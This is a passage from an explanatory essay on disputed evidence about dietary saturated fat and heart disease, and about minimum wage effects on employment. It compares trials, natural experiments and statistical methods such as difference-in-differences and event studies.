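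In a *Research Review* by Harvard's Nutrition Source, the nutrition researcher Walter Willett called the trial a failure for reasons beyond the investigators' control. State hospitals were discharging patients in those years, and nearly three quarters of the participants left within the first year. Willett says the investigators had wanted to follow almost 10,000 people for at least three years, but the average time on the diets was 384 days, so the trial collected about a third of the planned person-years. The records cannot show what a longer trial would have found, because only 1,568 patients ate the diets for more than two years.

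Another objection concerns trans fats, which raise cholesterol and form when manufacturers partly harden vegetable oil with hydrogen. Willett argues that the special corn-oil margarine, although lower in trans fat overall, probably contained more of the most dangerous types. Ramsden and colleagues reply that the control group ate ordinary margarines and shortenings, which were rich in trans fat. If so, trans fat should have made the corn-oil diet look better. Nobody can test either claim, because no record of the diets' trans fat content survives.

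Critics of the diet-heart hypothesis, by contrast, use trans fat to question the trials that support it. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* cites measurements from the 1950s in which trans fats made up 23 to 42 percent of the fatty acids in shortenings and margarines. Researchers at the time often counted these products as saturated fat. In an old trial that favored vegetable oil, the benefit could therefore have come from removing trans fat rather than saturated fat.

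Willett also points out that the corn-oil diet contained more linoleic acid than any group recommends and almost no omega-3 fat, another kind of polyunsaturated fat. Every patient on this diet ate much the same mixture, so the trial cannot show whether omega-3 would have changed the result. Researchers can compare it with trials of other oils, but those trials also differed in their patients and length.

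The autopsies are just as hard to interpret. Pathologists had examined 295 of the patients who died, but Ramsden's team recovered only 149 of the files. In those files, 31 of 76 patients from the corn-oil group and 16 of 73 from the control group had signs of a heart attack. Half of these patients had spent less than 300 days in the trial, and the missing files could change the comparison.

Two other institutional trials had results more favorable to vegetable oil. In a Los Angeles veterans' home, researchers assigned 424 men to a diet high in unsaturated fat and 422 to a control diet, for up to eight years. Heart attacks, strokes and other complications of diseased arteries affected 66 men on the experimental diet and 96 on the control diet, but total deaths were almost equal. *A Controlled Clinical Trial of a Diet High in Unsaturated Fat* reports more deaths from other causes on the experimental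 diet (85 against 71) and no significant difference in the extent of artery deposits at autopsy. The investigators thought the extra deaths probably did not reflect a toxic effect of the diet.

The other trial took place in two mental hospitals near Helsinki from 1959 to 1971. *Effect of cholesterol-lowering diet on mortality from coronary heart disease* (1979) describes how one hospital replaced almost all dairy fat with vegetable oil for about six years while the other kept its usual food, and then they switched. Coronary deaths among men were about half as frequent on the vegetable-oil diet. However, the researchers assigned diets to whole hospitals, not to individual patients, so any other difference between the two hospitals, or between the earlier and later years, could have influenced the comparison.

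### A trial in heart patients

Researchers in Sydney recruited 458 men aged 30 to 59 who had recently had a heart attack or a similar coronary emergency. From 1966 to 1973 they gave 221 of them safflower oil and safflower margarine, and told them to get less than 10 percent of their calories from saturated fat and about 15 percent from polyunsaturated fat. The other 237 received no particular dietary advice. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues also recovered these data, in *Use of dietary linoleic acid for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (2013).

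During a median of 39 months, 39 men in the safflower group (17.6 percent) died, compared with 28 (11.8 percent) in the control group, a difference of 11 deaths. The hazard ratio was 1.62 (confidence interval 1.00 to 2.64) for all deaths and 1.74 (1.04 to 2.92) for deaths from coronary disease. At the control group's death rate, a trial would have needed about 11,200 men per group to detect a 10 percent reduction in deaths. An assessment published by the Science Media Centre described the safflower trial as a small study whose data tended to indicate a slightly higher risk.

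Critics again suspect trans fat in the margarine. The researchers did not record how much trans fat the men ate, so nobody can check directly. Ramsden and colleagues argue that the safflower group probably ate less trans fat than the controls, because the group gave up ordinary margarine and shortening. As a rough test, Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for monounsaturated fat, which would have included most trans fat, and the link between linoleic acid and cardiovascular death hardly changed. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect substitute and that they could not rule out effects of other nutrients.

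The contrast between the diets was also smaller than planned, because some men in the control group switched from butter to polyunsaturated margarine on their own. This cannot easily explain the extra deaths in the safflower group, because if the oil was harmful, the switch would have made the harm look smaller. Givens notes that about 70 percent of the men smoked when the trial began, which makes the results harder to apply to people today.

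### Two later trials

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research program, ran a diet trial with 48,835 women aged 50 to 79, mainly to test whether a low-fat diet prevents cancer. The trial randomly assigned 40 percent of the women to group sessions where they learned to cut total fat to 20 percent of calories and eat more vegetables, fruit and grains. After about eight years, the hazard ratio for coronary disease was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.06).

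The trial was close to the size that the planners of the 1960s had wanted, but the two groups ate fairly similar diets. In the sixth year, the share of calories from saturated fat was only 2.9 percentage points lower in the low-fat group. These women had also cut back on polyunsaturated fat, a type that lowers cholesterol, and their LDL cholesterol fell by only 3.6 mg/dL more than the other women's. Critics who attribute the trial's result to the small difference in diet can point to these measurements. The trial provides little evidence about the effects of a larger reduction in saturated fat or a switch to vegetable oil.

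PREDIMED, a Spanish trial with 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease, tested a different dietary change. Two groups received advice on a Mediterranean diet along with free extra-virgin olive oil or nuts, and a third received advice to eat less fat. In 2013 the investigators reported that heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were about 30 percent less frequent in the two Mediterranean groups than in the third. They later discovered that some participants had not been individually randomized. Some had joined the same group as another member of their household, and at one site an investigator had assigned entire clinics to groups.

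In June 2018 the investigators retracted the article and published a new analysis, with hazard ratios of 0.69 for the olive oil group and 0.72 for the nut group. The results were similar when they left out 1,588 people whose assignment was in doubt, so the known faults probably did not produce the whole result, though undiscovered faults could still have affected it. Even if the result is correct, PREDIMED provides little evidence about saturated fat, because the groups differed mainly in how much olive oil and how many nuts they ate.

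### The indirect argument through LDL

Besides these trials, defenders of the limits on saturated fat cite separate evidence for the two steps of the diet-heart hypothesis, that saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol and that LDL causes heart disease. Researchers can test each step far more easily than the whole chain.

Small feeding experiments are enough to test the first step, because cholesterol responds within weeks. Ronald Mensink pooled such experiments for the World Health Organization in 2016 and found that LDL fell by about 0.28 mmol/L (11 mg/dL) when polyunsaturated fat replaced saturated fat as the source of 5 percent of calories. Ramsden and colleagues accept this step. *Re‐examination of statistical relationships between dietary fats and other risk factors* (Ou, Zhang and Ru, 2024) confirmed with a different statistical test that the Minnesota diet lowered cholesterol.

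Evidence for the second step comes from randomized trials of statins, drugs that lower LDL. In 2010 a collaboration that pools these trials reported that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL prevented about 22 percent of heart attacks, strokes and related events over roughly five years. Statins may have other effects, so researchers also use genetic evidence.

Mendelian randomization treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. Chance largely decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. Some variants lower LDL from birth, and carriers should otherwise resemble non-carriers. If carriers have less heart disease, lower LDL is a likely reason. This inference requires assuming that the variant affects the heart only through LDL and is not more common in groups that are healthier for other reasons. Researchers can make these assumptions more plausible by comparing variants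 in several genes that lower LDL in different ways.

One study found that Black Americans with certain variants of a gene called PCSK9 had 28 percent lower LDL and 88 percent less coronary disease, although the second figure is imprecise because very few carriers fell ill. A 2012 analysis of variants in six genes found about 55 percent less coronary disease for each 1 mmol/L of lower LDL. This is a much larger benefit than in the statin trials, probably because the carriers had low LDL all their lives.

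By these figures, a fall in LDL of 0.28 mmol/L from a change in diet should reduce heart attacks and related events by roughly 7 percent over five years if it works like a statin, and coronary disease by roughly 20 percent over a lifetime if it works like the gene variants. At a five-year risk of 5 percent, a trial would need about 59,000 people per group to detect the 7 percent reduction. Such an effect would matter in a large population, but hardly any diet trial could have detected it. In the Women's Health Initiative, the difference in LDL was so small that the expected reduction would be only about 2 percent, which is consistent with the hazard ratio of 0.97.

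The conclusion follows from the two steps only if changing the fat has no other effect on the heart large enough to cancel the benefit of lower LDL. Ramsden and colleagues doubt this. They point out that some treatments that lower LDL reduce heart disease, others have no clear effect, and a few may increase it. They suggest that linoleic acid makes LDL particles easier to oxidize, which could damage the arteries even as the amount of LDL falls. Givens raises another difficulty, citing the PURE cohort study. People in the study who ate more saturated fat had more LDL, but also more HDL cholesterol, which is associated with lower risk, and a lower ratio of total cholesterol to HDL. HDL's association with lower risk does not establish that it protects the heart, so LDL remains the better supported cause of heart disease.

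### Does the Minnesota result refute the argument?

In Minnesota cholesterol fell and deaths did not, but the trial was too small to rule out the benefit that the LDL argument predicts. Cholesterol differed between the groups by 26 mg/dL (0.67 mmol/L). In the statin trials, deaths from all causes fell by about 10 percent for each 1 mmol/L drop in cholesterol, so the expected reduction in deaths in Minnesota was about 7 percent. The trial recorded 517 deaths. If these were split evenly between equal groups, the confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.84 to 1.19, which includes a 7 percent reduction. Researchers would need roughly 6,000 deaths to detect such a reduction reliably. Statins also prevent less disease in the first year than later, and most of the Minnesota patients stayed for less than a year.

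So even if the LDL argument is correct, one would expect a trial of this size and length to show no benefit. The result is somewhat stronger evidence against the larger benefit that the investigators expected. They had calculated from associations in cohort studies that 2,490 to 11,645 participants would be enough to show a difference in coronary disease within five years.

A second Minnesota finding seems more damaging, though Ramsden's team agrees that it cannot establish causation. In the recovered data, each 30 mg/dL fall in a patient's cholesterol was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.22, interval 1.14 to 1.32). The trial randomized patients' diets, not the changes in their cholesterol, so this comparison is as open to confounding as a cohort study. Serious illness, for example, can lower cholesterol before it causes death. The result hardly changed when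 the team adjusted for changes in weight and blood pressure, which can indicate frailty, but these are crude measures of illness.

The association between large falls in cholesterol and more deaths was also about as strong in the control group, where the diet had barely lowered cholesterol, so something other than corn oil was probably responsible. Among patients under 65, there was no association (hazard ratio 1.01). Ou and colleagues found a significant relationship between cholesterol changes and deaths in the control group but not in the corn-oil group. They describe these as cardiovascular deaths, but Ramsden's team had recovered no causes of death, so Ou's results do not isolate heart disease either.

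The Sydney trial is harder to reconcile with the LDL argument. Cholesterol fell by 13.3 percent in the safflower group and 5.5 percent in the control group, yet the confidence interval for coronary deaths excluded any benefit. A defender of the argument can reply that the trial included only about 60 coronary deaths and that the margarine may have contained trans fat. If Ramsden's explanation is right, safflower oil itself is harmful, and the trial shows little about replacing saturated fat with anything else. The surviving data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

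A decisive trial would have to overcome the problems of the 1960s and some new ones. In 2016 Ramsden and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone would run another trial as large as the Minnesota one. The hospitals had allowed that trial without consent forms because they considered both diets acceptable hospital food, and free surplus food from the government reduced the cost of the meals. Today many people at high risk of a heart attack take statins, which lower LDL much more than changing cooking fat does. This leaves fewer heart attacks to prevent, so a new trial would need even more participants.

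## Minimum wage research: how each new method reopened the question

No government assigns its minimum wage at random. A legislature sets one minimum for everyone in its territory, and voters would be unlikely to accept a lottery that applied the minimum to one restaurant but not to the one next door. The lottery would also distort the result, because workers and customers could move between the two restaurants.

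Randomizing whole states would avoid most of this, but there are only 50. Suppose 25 states, chosen at random, raised their minimum, and that the two-year growth of low-wage employment normally varies between states with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. By the 80 percent power rule from the diet trials, the experiment could reliably detect a job loss of 2.4 percent or more. At an own-wage elasticity (OWE) of −0.13, the median in published studies, a law that raises pay by 7 percent removes 0.9 percent of jobs, and detecting a loss that small would take about 340 states.

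The economist John Horton randomized a wage floor on a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work by the hour. *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2025) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned each new job opening a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour, or none. With a minimum, hired workers earned more per hour, but somewhat fewer employers hired anyone, and hours worked fell sharply. Part of the fall in hours came from employers choosing more productive workers, who finished the job faster.

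Confounding cannot explain these results, but a legal minimum differs from this experiment in several ways. A worker who lost out on one opening could apply for another that had no minimum. When a law covers a whole market, workers lose that option, and employers cannot count on the higher wage to attract better applicants, because their competitors must pay it too. The platform later imposed a minimum on all its jobs, and Horton again found a shift toward more productive workers, though without randomization. The experiment is good evidence that employers respond to a wage floor by being choosier, but it provides little evidence on whether a restaurant cuts staff, raises prices or closes when the law changes.

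### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

Economists have therefore relied on natural experiments. The best known began on April 1, 1992, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania by telephone before the increase and again late that year. Their paper, *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), reports the average number of jobs per restaurant, counting a part-time job as half a full-time one.

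| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Card and Krueger compared the two changes using a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in a treated group over the same period. Here it gives 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75, so the minimum wage increase appeared to add almost three jobs per restaurant. Constant differences between the two states do not bias this estimate. Pennsylvania's restaurants were larger to begin with, for example, but subtracting each state's earlier figure from its later one removes any constant difference in size.

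The method requires parallel trends, which means that without the increase, employment in both states would have changed by the same amount. New Jersey's restaurants would then have shrunk from an average of 20.44 jobs to 18.28. Nobody observed that decline, yet it accounts for most of the estimated gain, since actual employment in New Jersey barely changed. If something peculiar to Pennsylvania caused the fall there, the minimum wage increase did not cause most of the estimated gain.

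Card and Krueger partly answered this by comparing restaurants within New Jersey. Some already paid $5.00 or more, so the law hardly affected them. Those restaurants lost 2.04 jobs on average, about as many as the Pennsylvania restaurants, while the ones that had paid $4.25 gained 1.32. But the higher-paying restaurants may have differed from the rest in ways besides pay.

The usual 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.1 to 5.4 jobs, also understates the role of chance because it treats each restaurant as independent evidence. A bad year for Pennsylvania would have affected many of its restaurants together, and the comparison covered only two states.

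David Neumark and William Wascher doubted the accuracy of the telephone survey. They obtained payroll records from about 230 restaurants in the same chains and areas, and found that the survey figures for individual restaurants had fluctuated far more than the payroll figures. In the first version of their reanalysis, from 1995, employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6 percent relative to Pennsylvania, whereas the survey data for comparable restaurants showed a rise of 17.6 percent.

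Card and Krueger replied in 2000, when the *American Economic Review* published both papers. They used the reports that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance, instead of a telephone survey or a volunteer sample. In these records, employment grew about equally fast in the two states or slightly faster in New Jersey. They pointed out that Richard Berman, who ran a think tank with ties to the restaurant industry, had collected part of the payroll sample, and that the job losses were concentrated in that part. They also found no relative job losses in Pennsylvania after the federal minimum rose to $4.75 in 1996, an increase that affected Pennsylvania but not New Jersey.

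The official records made it hard to claim substantial job losses in New Jersey. They also gave much less support to a gain of almost three jobs per restaurant, and Card and Krueger now concluded that the effect was probably zero or slightly positive.

### State panels

A single case can mislead if something unusual happens in one state. Neumark and Wascher had already tried to avoid this in 1992 by combining data from all the states for 1973 to 1989. Earlier research had mostly followed national employment over time, so it had to estimate what would have happened without an increase by extrapolating from the past, as Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez explain in their history of the methods. With data from many states, researchers could base that estimate on the states that had not raised their minimum.

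The usual statistical model for such data is a two-way fixed-effects regression:

employment in a state and year = β × minimum wage + a constant for the state + a constant for the year + error

The state constant accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year constant accounts for national booms and recessions. The coefficient β then measures whether employment is unusually low for that state and year when the minimum wage is unusually high. Neumark and Wascher found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1 to 2 percent.

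Card, Krueger and Lawrence Katz objected to Neumark and Wascher's result in 1994, partly because it depended on adjusting for how many teenagers were in school. A teenager who loses a job may go back to school, so the adjustment can distort the estimate. Neumark and Wascher replied that they still found job losses when they used other measures of enrollment.

A more lasting objection was that the states being compared were not on parallel trends. The states that raised their minimum wages were mostly in the Northeast and on the West Coast, while many in the South stayed at the federal minimum and grew faster for other reasons. In a regression that compares all the states, the slower growth in the states that raised their minimums can look like an effect of the minimum wage.

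### Bordering counties

In *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders* (2010), Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich made a closer comparison by pairing counties that touch across a state line. They reasoned that neighboring counties share a regional economy. If a factory closes nearby, restaurants on both sides lose customers.

Using restaurant data from 1990 to 2006, they first ran the conventional regression on all counties and found an elasticity of employment with respect to the minimum wage of −0.18. When they compared each border county only with its neighbor, the elasticity was 0.02. They concluded that the apparent job losses came from regional trends unrelated to minimum wages. But the border estimate was less precise. Its confidence interval ran from about −0.18 to 0.21, so the lower end roughly matched the conventional estimate.

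Sylvia Allegretto, Dube and Reich made a similar argument about teenagers in 2011. When they compared states only with others in the same region and allowed each state its own long-run trend, the estimated job losses disappeared.

The next dispute was over whether neighbors are better controls. In *Revisiting the Minimum Wage-Employment Debate*, Neumark, Salas and Wascher (2012) argued that excluding a distant state discards good evidence if its employment had moved like the treated state's for years. They used a statistical procedure to choose comparison states by past employment, and it often chose distant ones. With these controls, they estimated a teenage employment elasticity of around −0.15.

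Neumark (2014) added that local controls might be biased toward finding no effect. Legislators may prefer to raise the minimum wage when their state's economy is doing well. Suppose two neighboring states usually move together, but one has a small boom and raises its minimum wage. The boom adds jobs just as the law removes some, so employment doesn't change relative to the neighbor's. Removing regional trends would then make the remaining differences between neighbors less random.

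Allegretto, Dube and colleagues (2016) answered in *Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies*, using teenage employment data from 1979 to 2014. When an algorithm selected which state trends to control for, they estimated an elasticity of −0.01. For each increase, they also built a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other states that matches the treated state's earlier employment. They found that this method did give more weight to nearby states, and it produced an elasticity of −0.04. Comparing bordering counties produced an elasticity of −0.06.

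Both sides had used past employment to choose comparison states, but they disagreed about which periods to match and which states were eligible, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether neighboring states were good comparisons. A close match in the past makes parallel trends afterward more plausible but does not guarantee them.

The border dispute later moved to commuting zones that cross a state line. A commuting zone is an area within which most people both live and work. Critics of the earlier border studies again found job losses. Defenders replied that the losses came from data for the 1990s, when minimum wage increases were few and small and employment trends on the two sides already differed. They found no losses in data from after 2000.

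### Counting jobs by wage level

Teenagers and restaurant workers are rough proxies for the workers a minimum wage affects. Many teenagers earn more than the minimum, and most minimum-wage workers are not teenagers. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer therefore counted jobs by wage.

Suppose a state where 50,000 jobs pay between $9 and $10 raises its minimum wage from $9 to $10. Almost all of those jobs must disappear from that range, because paying less than $10 is now illegal. If employers keep the workers and raise their pay, about 50,000 extra jobs will appear at $10 or slightly more. If only 40,000 appear, the law eliminated 10,000 jobs. Cengiz and his co-authors called the jobs that disappear below the new minimum "missing" and the extra ones at or just above it "excess", and measured both relative to states without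 an increase.

"The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs" (2019) covers 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016 and counts jobs paying from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. In Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's replication of one version of this analysis, jobs below the new minimum fell by 1.69 percent of total employment, while jobs at or just above it rose by 1.66 percent, so the gain offset nearly all of the loss.

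The net change is close to zero, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to +0.41 percent of total employment. Only 1.69 percent of jobs were at stake, so the data are compatible with the loss of about a quarter of those jobs, or with a gain of the same size.

Because Cengiz and his co-authors looked at the whole range of wages, they could also check older methods. A minimum-wage increase from $9 to $10 should have little effect on jobs that pay $30. But when they ran a conventional two-way fixed-effects regression, much of the estimated job loss was among well-paid workers, which suggested that other economic changes in the states that raised their minimum wage were confounding the estimate.

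### When states act at different times

Econometricians meanwhile found a fault in two-way fixed-effects regressions themselves. In a 2021 article, Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that they combine many small difference-in-differences comparisons, including some in which a state that has already raised its minimum wage serves as the comparison for one that raises its own later. If the effect of the first increase is still growing, that comparison gives a biased estimate of the effect of the second.

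In a simple example, two states start with 100 low-wage jobs each. A minimum wage increase removes one job in its first year and two more in its second, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, which raises its minimum at the start of year 2 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| State B, which raises its minimum at the start of year 3 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Between years 1 and 2, A loses one job and B loses none, which correctly gives an effect of −1. Between years 2 and 3, B raises its minimum wage and loses one job while A loses two, so B's increase appears to have added a job. The regression averages the −1 and the +1, giving an estimate of zero even though both increases destroyed jobs.

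In this example the fault hides job losses, but with other patterns it can make losses appear where there were none. In the minimum wage dispute, the researchers who wanted to abandon the old regression were mainly those who found no losses. They recommended an event study, which examines each increase within a fixed window of years. Cengiz and his co-authors introduced a "stacked" version, which compares each increase with its own set of states, about 28 on average, that did not change their minimum during the window. The researchers then combine all 138 comparisons.

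In a 2024 handbook chapter reviewing the field, Dube and Lindner wrote that this approach should be the default for difference-in-differences studies of minimum wages. For restaurants, their event study gave an OWE of −0.03, while a two-way fixed-effects regression over a longer period gave −0.52. Both estimates are imprecise, but the gap between them made it look as though the old method had produced the job losses found in earlier studies.

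### The newest method with other choices

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accepted the event-study design and tested whether it implies that no jobs are lost. They used the same 138 increases and nearly the same data as Cengiz and his co-authors, but measured and weighted employment differently. They also counted jobs at all wage levels. The table gives the average change in total employment over the five years after a minimum wage increase of about 10 percent, with 95 percent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

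| Outcome | States weighted by population | States weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs divided by current population | −0.13% (−0.89 to +0.62) | +0.11% (−0.50 to +0.73) |
| Jobs divided by a fixed population | −0.61% (−1.15 to −0.07) | −1.32% (−2.05 to −0.58) |
| Number of jobs, in logarithms | −0.52% (−1.06 to +0.02) | −1.38% (−2.06 to −0.69) |

In the first row, which uses the original outcome, the effect is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates become negative when the population is fixed or left out. For restaurants, all the estimates are negative, including those with the original outcome, and range from −0.9 to −2.0 percent. The corresponding own-wage elasticities (OWEs) are between −0.57 and −1.44. An OWE below −1 means that restaurant workers as a group lose more from fewer jobs than they gain from higher pay.

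They also found that 58 of the 138 increases came less than five years after another increase in the sample from the same state, so employment before the later increase already included the effects of the earlier one. When they dropped those 58, most of the estimated losses grew, and the apparent decline in employment shortly before the increases disappeared.

### Jobs or jobs per person

Much of this disagreement depends on whether researchers measure the number of jobs or the ratio of jobs to residents. Suppose a state has 1,000 jobs and 2,000 residents when it raises its minimum wage, and some years later it has 980 jobs and 1,950 residents. The number of jobs has fallen by 2 percent, but the employment rate has risen from 50.0 to 50.3 percent because the population has fallen by 2.5 percent.

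Either can be right, depending on why the residents left. If housing costs drove them out, the state would have lost about 2.5 percent of its jobs anyway and ended with 975. Compared with that, the minimum wage saved five jobs. If people left because the minimum wage had made work harder to find, their departure is part of its effect, and the law eliminated 20 jobs. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) presents both sides of this argument. Dividing by population is a reasonable way to remove the effect of unrelated migration, but it also removes the effect of migration that the law caused.

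Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez think the minimum wage increases caused the fall in population. When they weighted states equally, population fell by about 0.8 percent after an increase. When they weighted states by population, it fell by only 0.2 percent, which could be due to chance. They also point out that Cengiz and his co-authors gave no reason for dividing by population.

The size of the larger estimate is a reason to doubt it. The average state in the equally weighted data has about 62 jobs per 100 residents, so a 1.38 percent job loss is 0.86 jobs per 100 residents. The population loss is 0.81 per 100 residents. Almost one person would have to leave the state, or decide not to move there, for every job lost. Some unemployed people move, but others stay and retire or live with their families, so a response this large seems unlikely unless something else also reduced the population.

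In the equally weighted estimate with a fixed population, nearly two-thirds of the lost jobs had paid at least $5 more than the new minimum. Cengiz and his co-authors would treat such losses as a sign of confounding. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reply that a minimum wage can force whole businesses to close, so that better-paid employees lose their jobs too. This surely happens in some restaurants, but it is a less plausible explanation for most of the jobs lost across a state's economy. Slower growth unrelated to the minimum wage would also explain both the departing residents and the missing well-paid jobs.

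Slower growth explains the restaurant results less well, because restaurant employment fell even relative to current population. The slowdown would also have to begin around the time of each increase, since Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found no earlier decline once they removed the overlapping increases. City Journal reports that the econometrician Jonathan Roth thinks earlier trends may be a bigger problem than their charts suggest. Some of the early debate about the paper took place on X, where Dube posted criticisms.

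### Whether California counts more than Wyoming

The handbook estimate depends on a different choice, how to weight the states. Dube and Lindner used 60 minimum wage increases and weighted states by population, so California counted more than 60 times as much as Wyoming. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reproduced the result almost exactly and then changed the weights. The table shows the change in restaurant jobs per resident.

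| | Weighted by population | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All states | −0.09% | −1.00% |
| Without California and New York | −1.05% | −1.27% |

The own-wage elasticity (OWE) changes from −0.03 to −0.38 with equal weights. The denominator hardly matters in this case, because the weighted estimate of the change in the number of jobs is also small, at −0.24 percent.

The choice of weights changes what a study estimates. Weighting states by population estimates the effect where the average American lives, while weighting them equally estimates the effect in the average state. If minimum wages do less damage in big states, the two estimates can differ and both be correct. A federal lawmaker might want the first, but a legislator in Kansas would learn little from an average that depends heavily on California.

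Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez suggest that effects are smaller in California and New York because pay is already high in their large cities, so raising the minimum wage affects pay less there. Their own earnings estimates do not fit this explanation well. Restaurant pay rose by 3.1 percent in the weighted sample with all states and by 2.4 percent without those two, so minimum wage increases seem to have affected pay at least as much in those two states. Employers in big cities may have more power over wages, or the two states' restaurants may have been booming for other reasons, but the averages do not show which.

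Another weakness of the pooled figures is that they give more weight to the early years after an increase than to the later ones. Dube and Lindner stopped following each increase when the next federal one was about to begin, so all 60 increases contribute to the first-year estimate but only 18 to the sixth-year estimate. If employers adjust slowly, the average gives too much weight to the time before they have adjusted. Excluding California and New York, the weighted loss is 1.05 percent in the pooled estimate but 1.77 percent when each year counts equally. However, the estimates for the later years are based on few increases.

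### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 a California law, AB 1228, raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for more than 500,000 workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations in the United States. According to Dube, the new minimum was about 77 percent of the state's median hourly wage, compared with 42 to 62 percent in earlier state increases. If high minimum wages destroy many jobs, the effect should have been easier to see here than after those earlier increases.

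Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, estimated a loss of 18,000 jobs by September 2024. They later revised and extended the work with a fourth author. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two public datasets as Dube. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts jobs from employers' unemployment insurance reports. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) link workers to employers, so they also show hiring and departures.

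| Estimated change in fast-food employment | QCEW | QWI |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | −3% | −1.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | about −3.5% | about −3.5% |
| Dube, conventional difference-in-differences | −1.4% | |
| Dube, synthetic difference-in-differences | −0.3% | |
| Dube, range of 16 specifications | | −0.6% to +1.7% |

One reason for the gap is the comparison group. In the 2025 version, Clemens and his co-authors compared California with fast food in the rest of the country. Dube used only the 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 still applied. The synthetic method weighted these states so that together they matched California's earlier path, with 61 percent of the weight on Idaho and 22 percent on Utah. This comparison removes most of the estimated job loss but makes the result depend heavily on two much smaller states. If Idaho's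 fast-food chains had a bad year for some local reason, California would look better than it should.

Both teams adjusted for earlier trends, but the adjustments moved their estimates in opposite directions. Clemens and colleagues found a relative decline of 2.7 percent in the raw data and 3.2 percent after the adjustment. Dube's reweighting reduced the decline from 1.4 to 0.3 percent. The estimated loss therefore depends on assumptions about how California's fast-food industry would have grown without the law, which is the same parallel-trends problem as in 1992.

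The estimates also cover different periods. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2023, and the 2025 estimate starts from that month. If employers cut jobs or stopped hiring before the new wage took effect in April 2024, a study that starts in April would miss it. Dube's QWI data stop in December 2024, nine months after the increase. The most favorable estimates thus cover the shortest period, and the two-year QWI estimate by Clemens and colleagues is clearly negative.

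Dube also thinks the QCEW exaggerates the loss. It counts everyone who was paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If one cook quits and another takes over within that period, the restaurant reports two workers for one position. Higher pay reduced turnover and therefore these double counts, so employment appeared to fall even where the number of positions stayed the same.

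This effect is real but small. The share of workers leaving in a quarter fell by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points. A quarter contains about six and a half two-week pay periods, so the count would fall by only about 0.5 to 0.9 percent even if every departing worker was replaced immediately. That could account for much of Dube's 1.4 percent but only a small part of the 3.5 percent. The effect also cannot explain why Clemens and his co-authors find the same two-year decline in the QWI, the dataset that Dube treats as less affected.

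A third team, Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, used other data and found in April 2026 that the law raised weekly wages by 11 percent and did not reduce employment. Their sources included pay data from Glassdoor and Square, cellphone locations that show how many workers entered a restaurant, and menu prices from DoorDash (Rogelberg 2026, *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*). Private data like these can be more current and detailed than official counts, but they may represent the industry less well, since not every restaurant uses Square and not every worker's phone reports its location.

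Reich and Sosinskiy estimate that prices rose by only 1.5 percent. Reich explains that labor makes up about 30 percent of costs, so an 11 percent wage increase raises total costs by about 3 percent, and restaurants passed half of this on to customers. Such a small price increase would keep few customers away. In *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that prices rose by 3.3 to 3.6 percent in four California metropolitan areas relative to 17 others. That figure covers all food eaten away from home, including at full-service restaurants that were exempt from the law. Grocery prices did not show a similar rise, so general inflation in California is an unlikely cause. Larger price increases would make some job losses more plausible, but the two figures measure different prices.

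Clemens and his co-authors cover a longer period, which introduces a new source of confounding. Rogelberg cites research from the University of California, Merced, in which private employment in California fell by 3.1 percent after the federal government stepped up immigration raids. Fast-food chains may have lost more or fewer workers than other employers. Comparisons with Idaho or the whole country cannot separate the effect of the raids from that of the minimum wage unless the raids affected those places equally.

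The teams disagree less about what the law did for workers as a group. If pay rose by 7 percent and employment fell by 3.5 percent, the OWE is −0.5, and total fast-food wages still rose by about 3 percent. With Dube's preferred estimate, they rose by nearly 7 percent. Neither dataset records hours, so shifts may have become shorter without affecting either figure. A rise in total wages does little for workers who lost their jobs, and the difference between a 3.5 and a 0.3 percent decline in employment is at least 16,000 jobs.

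One state's experience may be too noisy to resolve a difference of this size. Dube applied a simple before-and-after comparison to 27 state increases since 2010. The median OWE was −0.02, but the middle half of the estimates ran from −0.34 to +1.25, a wider range than all the California results together. Some of the spread arises because a few of the laws hardly changed pay, which makes the ratio unstable. The rest reflects both real differences among the laws and everything else that happened to restaurants in those states. More quarters of data from California would not show which of these produced its result.

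## Why reviews of the same studies reach different conclusions

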